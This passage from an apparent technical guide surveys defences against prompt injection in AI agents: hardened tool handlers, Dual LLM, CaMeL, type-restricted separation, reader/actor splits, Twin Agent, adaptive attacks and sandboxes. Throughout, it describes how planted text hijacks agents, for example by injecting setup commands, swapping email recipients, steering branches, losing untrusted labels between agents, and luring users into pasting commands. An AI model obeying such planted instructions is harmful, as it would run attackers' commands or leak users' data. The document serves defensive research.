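Approving a plan can also give the agent more authority, because the first approval option normally switches the session to auto mode. If a page the agent read during planning led it to include an attacker's step, the user may approve that step along with the rest of the plan.

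For a research agent, `dontAsk` mode with a short list of approved tools and a rule denying Bash is therefore better than plan mode. The list must also leave out any other tool that can start programs, including tools from connected services.

### A check that refuses by default

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main protection. Where that isn't possible, it prefers a separate handler for each tool over a list of safe commands. A sound handler avoids judging arbitrary commands and accepts only requests it fully understands. Together, the audits suggest these steps:

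1. **Use no shell.** The handler starts one fixed program directly, so no shell expands variables or joins commands.
2. **Take the arguments separately.** The model fills in named fields, such as a search term, and never writes the command line.
3. **Permit options program by program.** The developer chooses the few options the task needs. The handler also marks where the options end, so the program treats everything after that point as data.
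4. **Resolve paths before checking them.** A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a path that appears to be inside a permitted folder can lead elsewhere. The handler has to check the real location.
5. **Refuse everything else.** An unknown field, an unusual value or a failed check ends the request.

Claude Code's own file tools illustrate the fourth step. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and its real location match, while a deny rule applies if either does. Just before opening a file, the tool confirms that the path still leads to the location it checked.

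### Replacing a search command with search(text, folder)

Suppose a research agent uses a shell command to look for phrases in a folder of downloaded papers. The developer removes the shell tool and provides a function with two fields, `text` and `folder`. In simplified Python, with `refuse` and `run` standing for the developer's own code, it could look like this:

```python
def search(text, folder):
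    root = realpath(PAPERS)
    target = realpath(join(root, folder))
    if target != root and not target.startswith(root + "/"):
        refuse()
    if not 1 <= len(text) <= 200:
        refuse()
    return run(["/usr/bin/rg", "--no-config", "--fixed-strings",
                "--", text, target], shell=False, env={}, timeout=10)
```

`PAPERS` is the folder the developer chose, and `realpath` follows any links to find a path's real location. If `folder` leads outside `PAPERS`, the function rejects it. Otherwise it starts ripgrep, a text-search program, from a fixed location, so a malicious program with the same name in the current folder can't run instead. `env={}` keeps ripgrep from receiving the user's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys.

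The developer has also hard-coded ripgrep's options. One stops it from reading extra options from a configuration file, and another makes it treat the search term as literal text. The two hyphens mark the end of the options, as Trail of Bits recommends. If planted instructions lead the model to supply a search term that looks like an option, ripgrep searches the papers for those characters.

The agent can no longer combine this search with other commands or search by a file's date unless the developer adds a field for that. Each new field needs its own check, but a developer can review two or three fields far more easily than every option of a search program.

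One gap remains because another program could replace the folder with a link between the check and the search. The agent can't do this if it has no tool for writing files, but a machine that runs other untrusted software needs another check when the files are opened. The function could also open and search the files itself, which would be slower but would avoid starting another program.

The function doesn't examine the text it returns. If one of the papers contains planted instructions, a search can bring them into the prompt, and the agent may use any of its other tools to follow them.

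## Design arguments for keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

Some researchers propose privilege separation, in which one model reads untrusted text and only a second model, which never sees that text, can act. They aim to prevent anything in the text from changing which commands run or with which arguments.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) splits this goal into two properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it takes belongs to a plan authorized in advance from the user's request. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data can neither determine which branch of that plan the agent takes nor fill in arguments that matter for security. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a document to a colleague. A planted instruction that makes the agent also run a program breaks control-flow integrity, while one that replaces the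 colleague's address breaks data-flow integrity.

Unlike command filters and approval classifiers, these designs don't depend on recognizing an attack. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted input must be unable to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they propose agents that can do less.

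### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early design of this kind. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, carries out the tool calls and stores the results in variables. The privileged model can refer to a variable by name but never receives its contents.

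Willison's example is a request to summarise an email. For the web page in the running example, the steps would be:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a call to fetch the page. The controller fetches it and stores the text as `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the page's text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
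4. The privileged model outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

If the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to run a setup program, the quarantined model might repeat the instruction in its summary, but it cannot run anything. The privileged model could run the program but never receives the instruction.

This protection depends on the controller never passing the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model. Willison worries that developers will break this rule by accident as they add features, and he calls his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The design also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which isn't true if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

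Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the pattern. Willison (2025) relays their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never reads the notes, then sends the document to that address.

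A shell makes this worse because if the privileged model plans to run whatever command `$VAR2` contains, an attacker who controls `$VAR2` controls the shell. The Dual LLM pattern prevents planted text from adding an action to the plan, but doesn't by itself prevent that text from supplying an action's arguments.

### Returning only restricted types

The Dual LLM pattern also prevents the privileged model from using anything in the text. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories and the controller checks that the answer is one of them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. It may also fill variables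 that the privileged model can't read.

Free text would break the guarantee. As David C explained, a model can't separate data from instructions, so any sentence the privileged model receives could act as an instruction. Having the quarantined model remove hostile passages first doesn't help, because the attacker may control that model's output. Even a wrong score between 0 and 10 can't carry an instruction to run a program.

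A long list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A very large number could too, so a careful developer would also limit the range of numbers.

They tested the method on three agents, each in a protected and an unprotected version:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected / protected | Successful attacks, unprotected / protected |
|---|---|---|---|
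| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The protection had no measurable downside for the first two agents because they needed little from the untrusted text. For shopping, the quarantined model reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, and the privileged agent received the median scores. For scheduling, the quarantined model converted the other person's emails into a list of predefined time slots.

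Bug reports were much harder to compress. The unprotected bug-fixing agent read the report and ran shell commands to repair the code, and the attacker's text, added to the end of the report, told it to create an unrelated file. The protected version worked as follows:

1. A quarantined agent read the report and returned the type of bug, the expected size of the fix, and the numbers of suspicious files and lines.
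2. A planning agent received those values but not the report, and wrote three possible plans.
3. A judging model read the report and returned the number of the best plan.
4. The privileged agent received the plan and the values from the first step, and repaired a clean copy of the code.

On 180 real bugs, repairs fell by about a third, from 123 to 81. Jacob and colleagues say this happened because the values couldn't convey the explanations in the reports.

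The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because each agent faced only one fixed attack text. Most of the support for the design comes from the argument from types, which covers only the text that a developer sends through the quarantined model. The protected shopping agent still read the rest of each product page directly, so a dishonest seller could have planted instructions in the description.

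The quarantined bug-fixing agent also had shell access. The design kept the attacker's text out of the final repair, but that text could still lead the agent to run commands in its isolated container.

### CaMeL and values that carry their origin

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) tackles the problem of Bob's address. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads untrusted text. A custom interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model where the plan requires it.

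The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags as recording where the value came from and who may read it. A computed value also depends on the origins of its inputs, so if an email is untrusted, so is any address that the quarantined model extracts from it. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but they are labels on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities were rights that one program could hand to another.

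Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce a policy that lets the assistant change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source. Willison's example policy lets the assistant send email without asking only if the recipient's address is trusted. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

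Tagging could also work without a second model. In the basic method of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read. This is safe but may be too strict, because after reading one hostile page the agent could no longer make any tool call that requires trusted input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping untrusted text away from the planning model avoids this restriction.

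### One permitted flow and one refused flow

Suppose the assistant in the running example uses CaMeL. The developer's policy lets it show any text to the user, but lets it run a command only if every part of the command came from the user or the developer. For the summary request, the privileged model might write this plan, in which `address` comes from the user's message:

```python
page = fetch(address)
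summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
show_user(summary)
```

The page contains an instruction to run a setup program. The plan has no step that runs programs, and the page can't add one, so the instruction can at most distort the summary.

Now suppose the user also asks the assistant to set up the tool that the page describes. The privileged model adds two lines:

```python
command = quarantined_model("Find the setup command", page)
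run_command(command)
```

This time the plan does run a command, but the page's author would choose it. The interpreter follows each value's origin and applies the policy:

| Value | Origin | Use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `address` | The user | Fetching the page | Allowed |
| `summary` | The page, through the quarantined model | Shown to the user | Allowed |
| `command` | The page, through the quarantined model | Run as a command | Refused |

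The interpreter allows or blocks a command based on where it came from, so disguising the command as harmless wouldn't help the attacker. It would block even a harmless command from the page, but the policy would have allowed the attacker's command if the user had typed it in the request.

Without a policy, CaMeL would have run the attacker's command instead of refusing it, because running a command was part of the plan. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that frequent approval requests tire users.

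The protection also depends on the interpreter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's tracking. If a plan chooses between two fixed folder names based on what a page contains, the interpreter can still label the chosen name as trusted, even though the page influenced the choice. The designs also assume that the tools are not malicious and work as intended.

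Software can check the plan before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues model all the orders in which the plan's steps could run and check them against rules, such as one requiring an assistant to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can rewrite the plan. A developer could use the same method to reject any research plan that contains a step for running commands.

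### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. The Dual LLM pattern is one, and CaMeL is an example of another, which they call code-then-execute. The other four are simpler:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text in a document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing, but the agent can't read documents |
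| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the arguments of later calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for its own document |
| Context-minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, because the pattern only guards against hostile requests |

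For research, map-reduce is the most useful of the four. If a user wants to know which of 200 papers report a clinical trial, a separate model can read each paper and answer yes or no. Malicious instructions in one paper can cause it to be wrongly included, but they can't affect the answers about the other 199. Context-minimization is relevant to the hosted assistant described earlier, where the customer may be the attacker.

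Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to an assistant that finds and organizes files on a user's computer. Fixing the list of commands in advance gives limited protection. Even if the plan allows only a search command and a move command, planted text could still cause the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The safer design uses a separate quarantined model for each file and restricts what that model can answer.

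For a programming assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert online documentation into a formal description of a library's functions, which could, for example, limit names to 30 characters. They think an attack is unlikely to survive this conversion. A 30-character name is still free text, so the design reduces the risk but doesn't give the guarantee that Jacob and colleagues get from allowing only numbers and fixed choices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report no measurements for any of their patterns.

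### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

A system of several agents can lose the guarantee even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, an agent that could query a database, and an agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2 and had no policies beyond the fixed plans. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the details to an outside email address as well.

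The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan that included the extra email. The attack works because the text loses its untrusted label when it passes between agents. It resembles the control-flow hijacking that Triedman and colleagues found.

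In multi-CaMeL, the fix proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, each message between agents has one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field and leaves the tags on the data attached. Trail of Bits had suggested a similar design, in which each input carries a record of its sources and the software blocks forbidden handovers.

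The researchers tested the repair with 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded on average. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded, all because text lost its label between agents. No attacks succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

Most of this improvement came from older models. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks used in the test, because attackers who adapt have found weaknesses in every leading model in public competitions. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much the design would help a current model against a determined attacker.

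### Research that depends on what the agent reads

Many research tasks are hard to plan in advance. An agent may find a paper that cites a better one, or learn that the product it was asked about has changed its name. An ordinary agent can respond with a new search, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps already in its plan.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a common test of agents under attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator shares among four helpers. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on 112 of these tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points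 on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it read anything. In some, a helper couldn't find the requested data, so it returned data for a nearby date or a similar machine, and the plan continued unchanged. A research agent could make the same mistake by citing last year's figures instead of this year's.

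Policies can also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension with Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks. CaMeL completed 49, and both systems blocked the same 17 for breaking a policy. The researchers don't report how many tasks Haiku 4.5 would complete unprotected, so the results don't show how much CaMeL reduces task completion overall.

Jacob and colleagues reply that restricted values let the privileged model take some account of the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the privileged model write a plan with many branches. When the plan runs, the system checks what is on the screen and takes the matching branch, without showing the screen to the privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that the drawback of this separation tends to shrink as models improve, though not in every case.

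A research-only agent can also avoid many of these designs' drawbacks. Its next step is usually another search or another page, not a command. If the system has no tool for running commands and no private data, a developer can let the agent choose those steps freely, because a hostile page can only waste its time or mislead it. If the agent can access private data, even fetching a page is risky, because the address can leak a secret, as DNS requests once could in Claude Code. CaMeL could block such a request, because its tags also record who may read a value.

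### False values of the right type

The more a plan depends on what the agent reads, the more an attacker can influence what the agent does without giving it any instructions. Suppose a plan tells the agent to install the older version of a library if the library's website reports a security problem. An attacker can get the older version installed by posting a false report there, even though every value has the right type and every step was in the plan. Researchers call this branch steering.

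Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL lets untrusted data choose among existing branches, since they define control-flow integrity as preventing such data from creating new ones. Jacob and colleagues likewise don't aim to stop misinformation, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that some of these attacks give the attacker little. For example, a file that tricks an assistant into treating it as an invoice achieves no more than a real invoice would.

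That reply works for a misfiled document but not for a branch that runs a program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tests another defence, in which the system uses more than one method to verify what it observed. This should help against a fake button on a screen, but two checks of the same false report could easily agree.

The most reliable protection for a research agent is to have no branch that runs a command. Branch steering can then still corrupt the report, as forged documents did in Wang and Mannby's experiments, but it can't start a program.

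### Summaries that mislead the user

In the permitted flow, attacker-influenced text reaches the user. The summary of a hostile page could contain a claim that the article is incomplete and that the user must paste a command into a terminal to see the rest. If the user does so, the command runs with the user's full rights, and neither the Dual LLM pattern nor CaMeL can block it.

Willison raised a similar problem in 2023. His example is a planted instruction that makes the quarantined model encode private data and tell the user to paste the result into a website in exchange for a funny picture. He recommends that assistants show clickable links only to approved sites, and that they restrict images in the same way because displaying an image can send data to its server. He generally distrusts models as attack detectors, but suggests that one could warn users about suspicious requests to copy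 and paste, since a mistaken warning would do little harm.

The user can also return the attacker's text to the assistant by pasting in a command recommended in the summary and asking the assistant to run it. CaMeL would label the command as trusted because it now comes from the user, and the policy in the traced example would let it run.

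## Tests of splitting the reader from the executor

Designs that guarantee control-flow integrity can make an agent much less useful, as Jacob and colleagues showed with their bug-fixing agent. Two systems from 2026 let the reading agent pass short pieces of ordinary text to the acting agent, instead of only restricted values. Neither system can rule out an attack, because the text can contain an instruction. The evidence for both is a measured attack success rate.

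### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, divided an email assistant into two agents with different tools:

- The reader receives the emails. Its only tool stores a summary.
- The actor can fetch that summary, send email and store a result. It never receives the emails themselves.

OpenClaw enforces the two tool lists, so planted text can't make the reader send anything. The attacker's goal in the experiment was an unauthorized email. No shell was involved, so the rates might differ for an actor that runs commands.

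In the full version, the reader writes its summary as JSON, which is text with named fields, here for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. Software then searches the message for email addresses, pieces of tool calls and common injection phrases. During the experiments it only recorded what it found and let every message through, so it didn't contribute to the results.

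The attacks came from a public competition with 839 participants, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 distinct attacks that had succeeded there and ran them against a single gpt-5-mini agent that could both read and send email. Of these, 649 (2.83%) worked, and Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 against three protected versions of the agent.

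| User's request | Attacks | Succeeded with JSON only | Succeeded with two agents only | Succeeded with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer a question from retrieved emails | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with an attack that steals a budget figure | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

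Requiring JSON alone stopped fewer attacks than separating the agents, because one agent still read the attack and could send email. Separating the agents stopped all but two attacks, even though the reader could write unrestricted text. With JSON added, successful attacks fell from two to zero, but that difference is too small to show that JSON helped.

### What 0 out of 649 covers

Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already worked, so the attack success rate against the single agent is 100% by definition. This selection makes the set harder than a random one, but it also distorts the comparison.

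First, a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Some of the 649 attacks may have worked by chance and would have failed on a second attempt even without protection. Cheng and Tsao don't report rerunning the single agent, so part of the fall from 649 to 92 could be due to chance.

Second, Cheng and Tsao never ran the other 22,250 attacks against the protected versions. An attack that fails on a single agent might work on a pair, for example because the reader's summary makes a clumsy instruction sound reasonable. Their success rates for the whole collection, such as 0.009% for two agents without JSON, are therefore correct only if none of the untested attacks would have worked.

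The tests didn't measure ordinary usefulness either. In every scenario the user wanted a summary or an answer, so the correct number of emails to send was always zero. An actor too cautious to send any email would have achieved the same perfect score. A fair test would include requests that require the actor to send something based on what the reader found.

Cheng and Tsao describe the protection as structural and independent of how the model behaves, which is true only of the reader, because it has no tool for sending email. In the full version, material from the attacks leaked into 63.7% of the reader's summaries. The actor could send email, so whether it acted on that material depended on the model. Cheng and Tsao accept that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to put usable instructions into the JSON fields.

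If the 649 attacks were independent and drawn at random, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.57%, by the same calculation as for Trajectory Labs. But many of the attacks could be variations on a few ideas, since Cheng and Tsao removed only those with identical text. More importantly, nobody wrote them to get past a reader. Triedman and colleagues wrote false error messages for multi-agent systems, and these often did get past a reader, although the models were older.

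### Twin Agent and the hint budget

A single summary suits a task with one reading step and one action. Fixing a bug takes dozens of steps, and what the agent needs to know changes along the way. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, therefore let the reading agent send a short hint before each action. For a bug report from a stranger, one step works like this:

1. The Explore Agent reads the bug report and everything the Safe Agent has done so far. It writes a hint, or nothing if the Safe Agent already knows enough. It also writes the command it would run itself, which the software never executes.
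2. The software cuts or blocks a hint that exceeds the length limit. A model then checks the hint and blocks it if it looks like a prompt injection.
3. The Safe Agent, which can't see the bug report, receives the hint with a warning that it is untrusted. It chooses a shell command, and the software runs it.
4. Both agents receive the command's output, and the cycle repeats.

The length limit is the hint budget. Hu and colleagues took the idea from compression methods that store only the difference between what the receiver already has and what it needs. They express the aim as a minimisation:

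minimise D(Safe Agent's action, undefended agent's action), subject to length(hint) ≤ b

Here D measures how different the two actions are, and b is the budget in characters. A good hint leads the Safe Agent to do what an unprotected agent would have done after reading everything. The formula only describes the goal. In practice, the Explore Agent is prompted to pass on missing facts and stay within the budget.

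A budget of 100 characters allows about one sentence, so a hint can still contain a command that deletes a file. Hu and colleagues rely on their observation that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to need long texts that gradually persuade the model. They assume that attackers will struggle to find a short hint that both gets past the detector and persuades the Safe Agent.

### Results on three benchmarks

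Hu and colleagues compared agents protected by Twin Agent with the same agents unprotected, on three sets of tasks. SWE-bench-injected has 232 real software bugs whose reports also contain an instruction to create or delete a file. AgentDojo covers office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and the 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent involve customer records and finance.

| Benchmark and model | Hint budget | Tasks completed, undefended / Twin Agent | Successful attacks, undefended / Twin Agent |
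|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 61.2% / 62.5% | 97.0% / 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 characters | 61.9% / 62.9% | 41.5% / 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 95.0% / 95.0% | 10.0% / 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 characters | 96.7% / 93.3% | 26.7% / 3.3% |

The bug-fixing result is the most relevant to agents with a shell. Twin Agent fixed 145 bugs and the unprotected agent fixed 142, effectively a tie. When Hu and colleagues allowed no communication, the acting agent fixed none because it could not learn what the bug was. Sending one sentence at a time was apparently enough to convey the explanations that Jacob and colleagues lost by allowing only restricted values, though the two studies used different sets of bugs.

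The AgentDojo average hides a drop in completion from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Completion rose in the other three groups. CaMeL completed 30.9% of the AgentDojo tasks and let no attacks through. Hu and colleagues had reduced its retry limit from ten to three, and they note that its developers reported a completion rate of about 35%.

SWE-bench-injected used only two attack texts, so the 0% is weak evidence about other wordings. The 3.3% on DecodingTrust-Agent represents two successful attacks in 60. Six succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.2, and the difference could be due to chance. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, successful attacks fell from 16 to two, which is more convincing.

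Hu and colleagues varied the budget from 50 to 200 characters on the bug-fixing task and also tried removing the limit. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but made attacks more likely to succeed. They measured bug fixing on 20 tasks and repeated each attack search ten times, so one task changes the completion rate by 5 percentage points and one search changes the attack rate by 10. These samples are large enough to show the direction of the trade-off but too small to pick a safe length. At 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the unprotected agent.

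The bug-fixing version also treats the project's own files as safe, so the Safe Agent reads them directly, along with the output of every command it runs. An attacker who can change a file in the project, as in Friendly Fire, can reach the Safe Agent without sending a hint.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All the results so far come from fixed attack sets, which the testers prepare in advance and don't adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two ways to adapt, which a serious attacker can combine: using knowledge of how the agent and its defence work, and improving the attack over many attempts by observing what happens.

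Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence it faces. Participants in the email competition knew which defences they faced, mostly detectors and special prompts, and received feedback on every attempt, so their attacks were adaptive against those defences. Cheng and Tsao tested their pair of agents on the same texts as a fixed set, so the attacks were not adapted to that pair.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. Fixed attacks succeeded against defences of this type as little as 1% of the time,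 and adaptive ones more than 95%. On a selected group of tests, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

None of the 12 defences separates a reader from an executor, so these results don't show that separation fails. They do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test cannot show that a defence is robust, only that a determined effort failed to break it.

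### Attackers who know about the split

Hu and colleagues tried this against the bug-fixing version of Twin Agent, with a limit of 100 characters. They used PAIR, a method in which one model writes an attack, receives the target's response and tries again. The attacking model had the detector's exact instructions and up to 100 rounds to find a hint that would make the Safe Agent create or delete a file. They ran 20 searches and kept one hint from each. They then added one of these hints, chosen at random, to each bug report, along with an instruction for the Explore Agent to copy the hint word for word.

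The Explore Agent copied the hint every time, so an attacker could decide exactly what it sent. The only remaining defences were the length limit, the detector and the Safe Agent's own judgement. No hint made the Safe Agent carry out the attack in its next action. Over complete bug-fixing runs, however, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. The attacks therefore succeeded in 4.7% of all tasks, compared with 0% for the fixed attacks.

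When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attacks succeeded in none of the 55 runs. They conclude that the original successes were random, which seems right, but random successes still help an attacker who can file many bug reports. At a 4.7% success rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 62% of the time. The reruns also illustrate the problem with choosing attacks because they worked once, as Cheng and Tsao did.

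PAIR optimised each hint only for the Safe Agent's next action, because searching over complete runs would have taken too many resources, so this wasn't the strongest possible attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design against adaptive attacks. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs. A separate worker reads the tool's output and fills in those fields, and the main agent never receives the rest of the output. Workers can call further tools, but a model must approve calls that might change something. If it rejects a call, another model removes suspicious passages and the worker tries again.

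With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time without protection and 0.78% with AgentSys. Against AgentSys, a handwritten attack aimed at the returned fields succeeded 1.43% of the time, and PAIR succeeded 2.06% of the time. PAIR was most successful on banking tasks, at 6.94%. Wen and colleagues consider the returned text fields the main remaining route for attacks.

They also tested separation by itself, without the approving model and the clean-up step. Fixed attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.54% to 56.10%. The full system completed 64.36%. Cheng and Tsao's study can't show whether their pair of agents has a similar drop in completed tasks.

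Adaptive attacks therefore did much less damage to these two split designs than to the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. But Nasr and colleagues put more effort into their attacks, using several kinds of search and a competition with more than 500 participants, while the tests of Twin Agent and AgentSys used PAIR and one handwritten attack.

### How the two designs compare

| | Two agents in OpenClaw | Twin Agent |
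|---|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary | One summary, in four JSON fields | A hint before each action, up to 100 or 200 characters |
| Who can act | Only the actor, which can send email | Only the Safe Agent, which runs shell commands in the bug-fixing test |
| Usefulness lost | Not measured | Little on average, but a large drop on Slack tasks and about double the cost for bug fixing |
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 0 of 649 | 0% to 3.3% |
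| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Not tested | 11 of 232 |

Twin Agent has the better evidence, even though its attack rates look worse, because Hu and colleagues measured usefulness and tried to break their own system. But Twin Agent's Explore Agent can send a hint at every step, while the OpenClaw reader sends one message per task. An attacker who controls the Explore Agent therefore gets many chances to influence the executor, and the budget limits each hint but not the total.

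Like several of the designs with guarantees, both remain vulnerable to false claims. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the reader withholds that claim, the assistant can't act on a genuine approval. If the reader passes it on, a false approval gets through too. They argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

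In their own experiment, attacks that manipulated this kind of context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The assistant was a single agent, so the figure doesn't apply to a split system. But many of the optimised hints in the Twin Agent test were similar, presenting the harmful action as a detail of the bug or a step needed to reproduce it. The Safe Agent often checked such claims against the project's files, which contained the information it needed. An actor that receives a claim about an approval or an outside website may have nothing to check it against.

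## Sandboxes for commands that agents run

Some research tasks need a shell, for example to run statistics on downloaded data. A sandbox limits the damage an attacker's command can do after every earlier defence has failed to stop it. It applies the same limits to all commands, so disguising a malicious command as a harmless one doesn't loosen them. The damage depends on which files, networks and credentials the command can reach, how long it can run, and whether anything it leaves behind will later run elsewhere.

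### What each layer restricts and still trusts

A program opens files, starts other programs and connects to servers through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest sandboxes restrict these calls. On Linux, seccomp allows or blocks them by type, which is enough to stop a process from opening network connections. It can't check which file a call refers to, so developers combine it with Landlock, which limits a process to listed paths. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts both files and network connections.

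A container gives a program its own view of the computer's files, processes and network connections. The program still makes system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel may let it escape the container. gVisor, a Google project, reduces that risk by putting a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel.

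A small virtual machine, such as one that Amazon's Firecracker runs, has its own kernel and simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or one of the simulated devices to reach the host.

A confidential virtual machine uses features of the processor to keep the host computer from reading or changing its memory. A sandbox has to protect the host from the agent, so a confidential virtual machine restricts an agent no more than an ordinary virtual machine would. The added protection is useful when the software that enforces the rules has to be protected from the host.

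| Layer | What it restricts | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt | The requests a process can make to the kernel | The kernel and the developer's rules |
| Container | The files, processes and networks a program can see | The same kernel, plus the container software |
| gVisor | Direct contact with the host's kernel | gVisor's own code and the parts of the kernel it uses |
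| Small virtual machine | Access to anything outside the machine | The hypervisor, its simulated devices and the processor |
| Confidential virtual machine | The host's access to the guest | The processor and its firmware |

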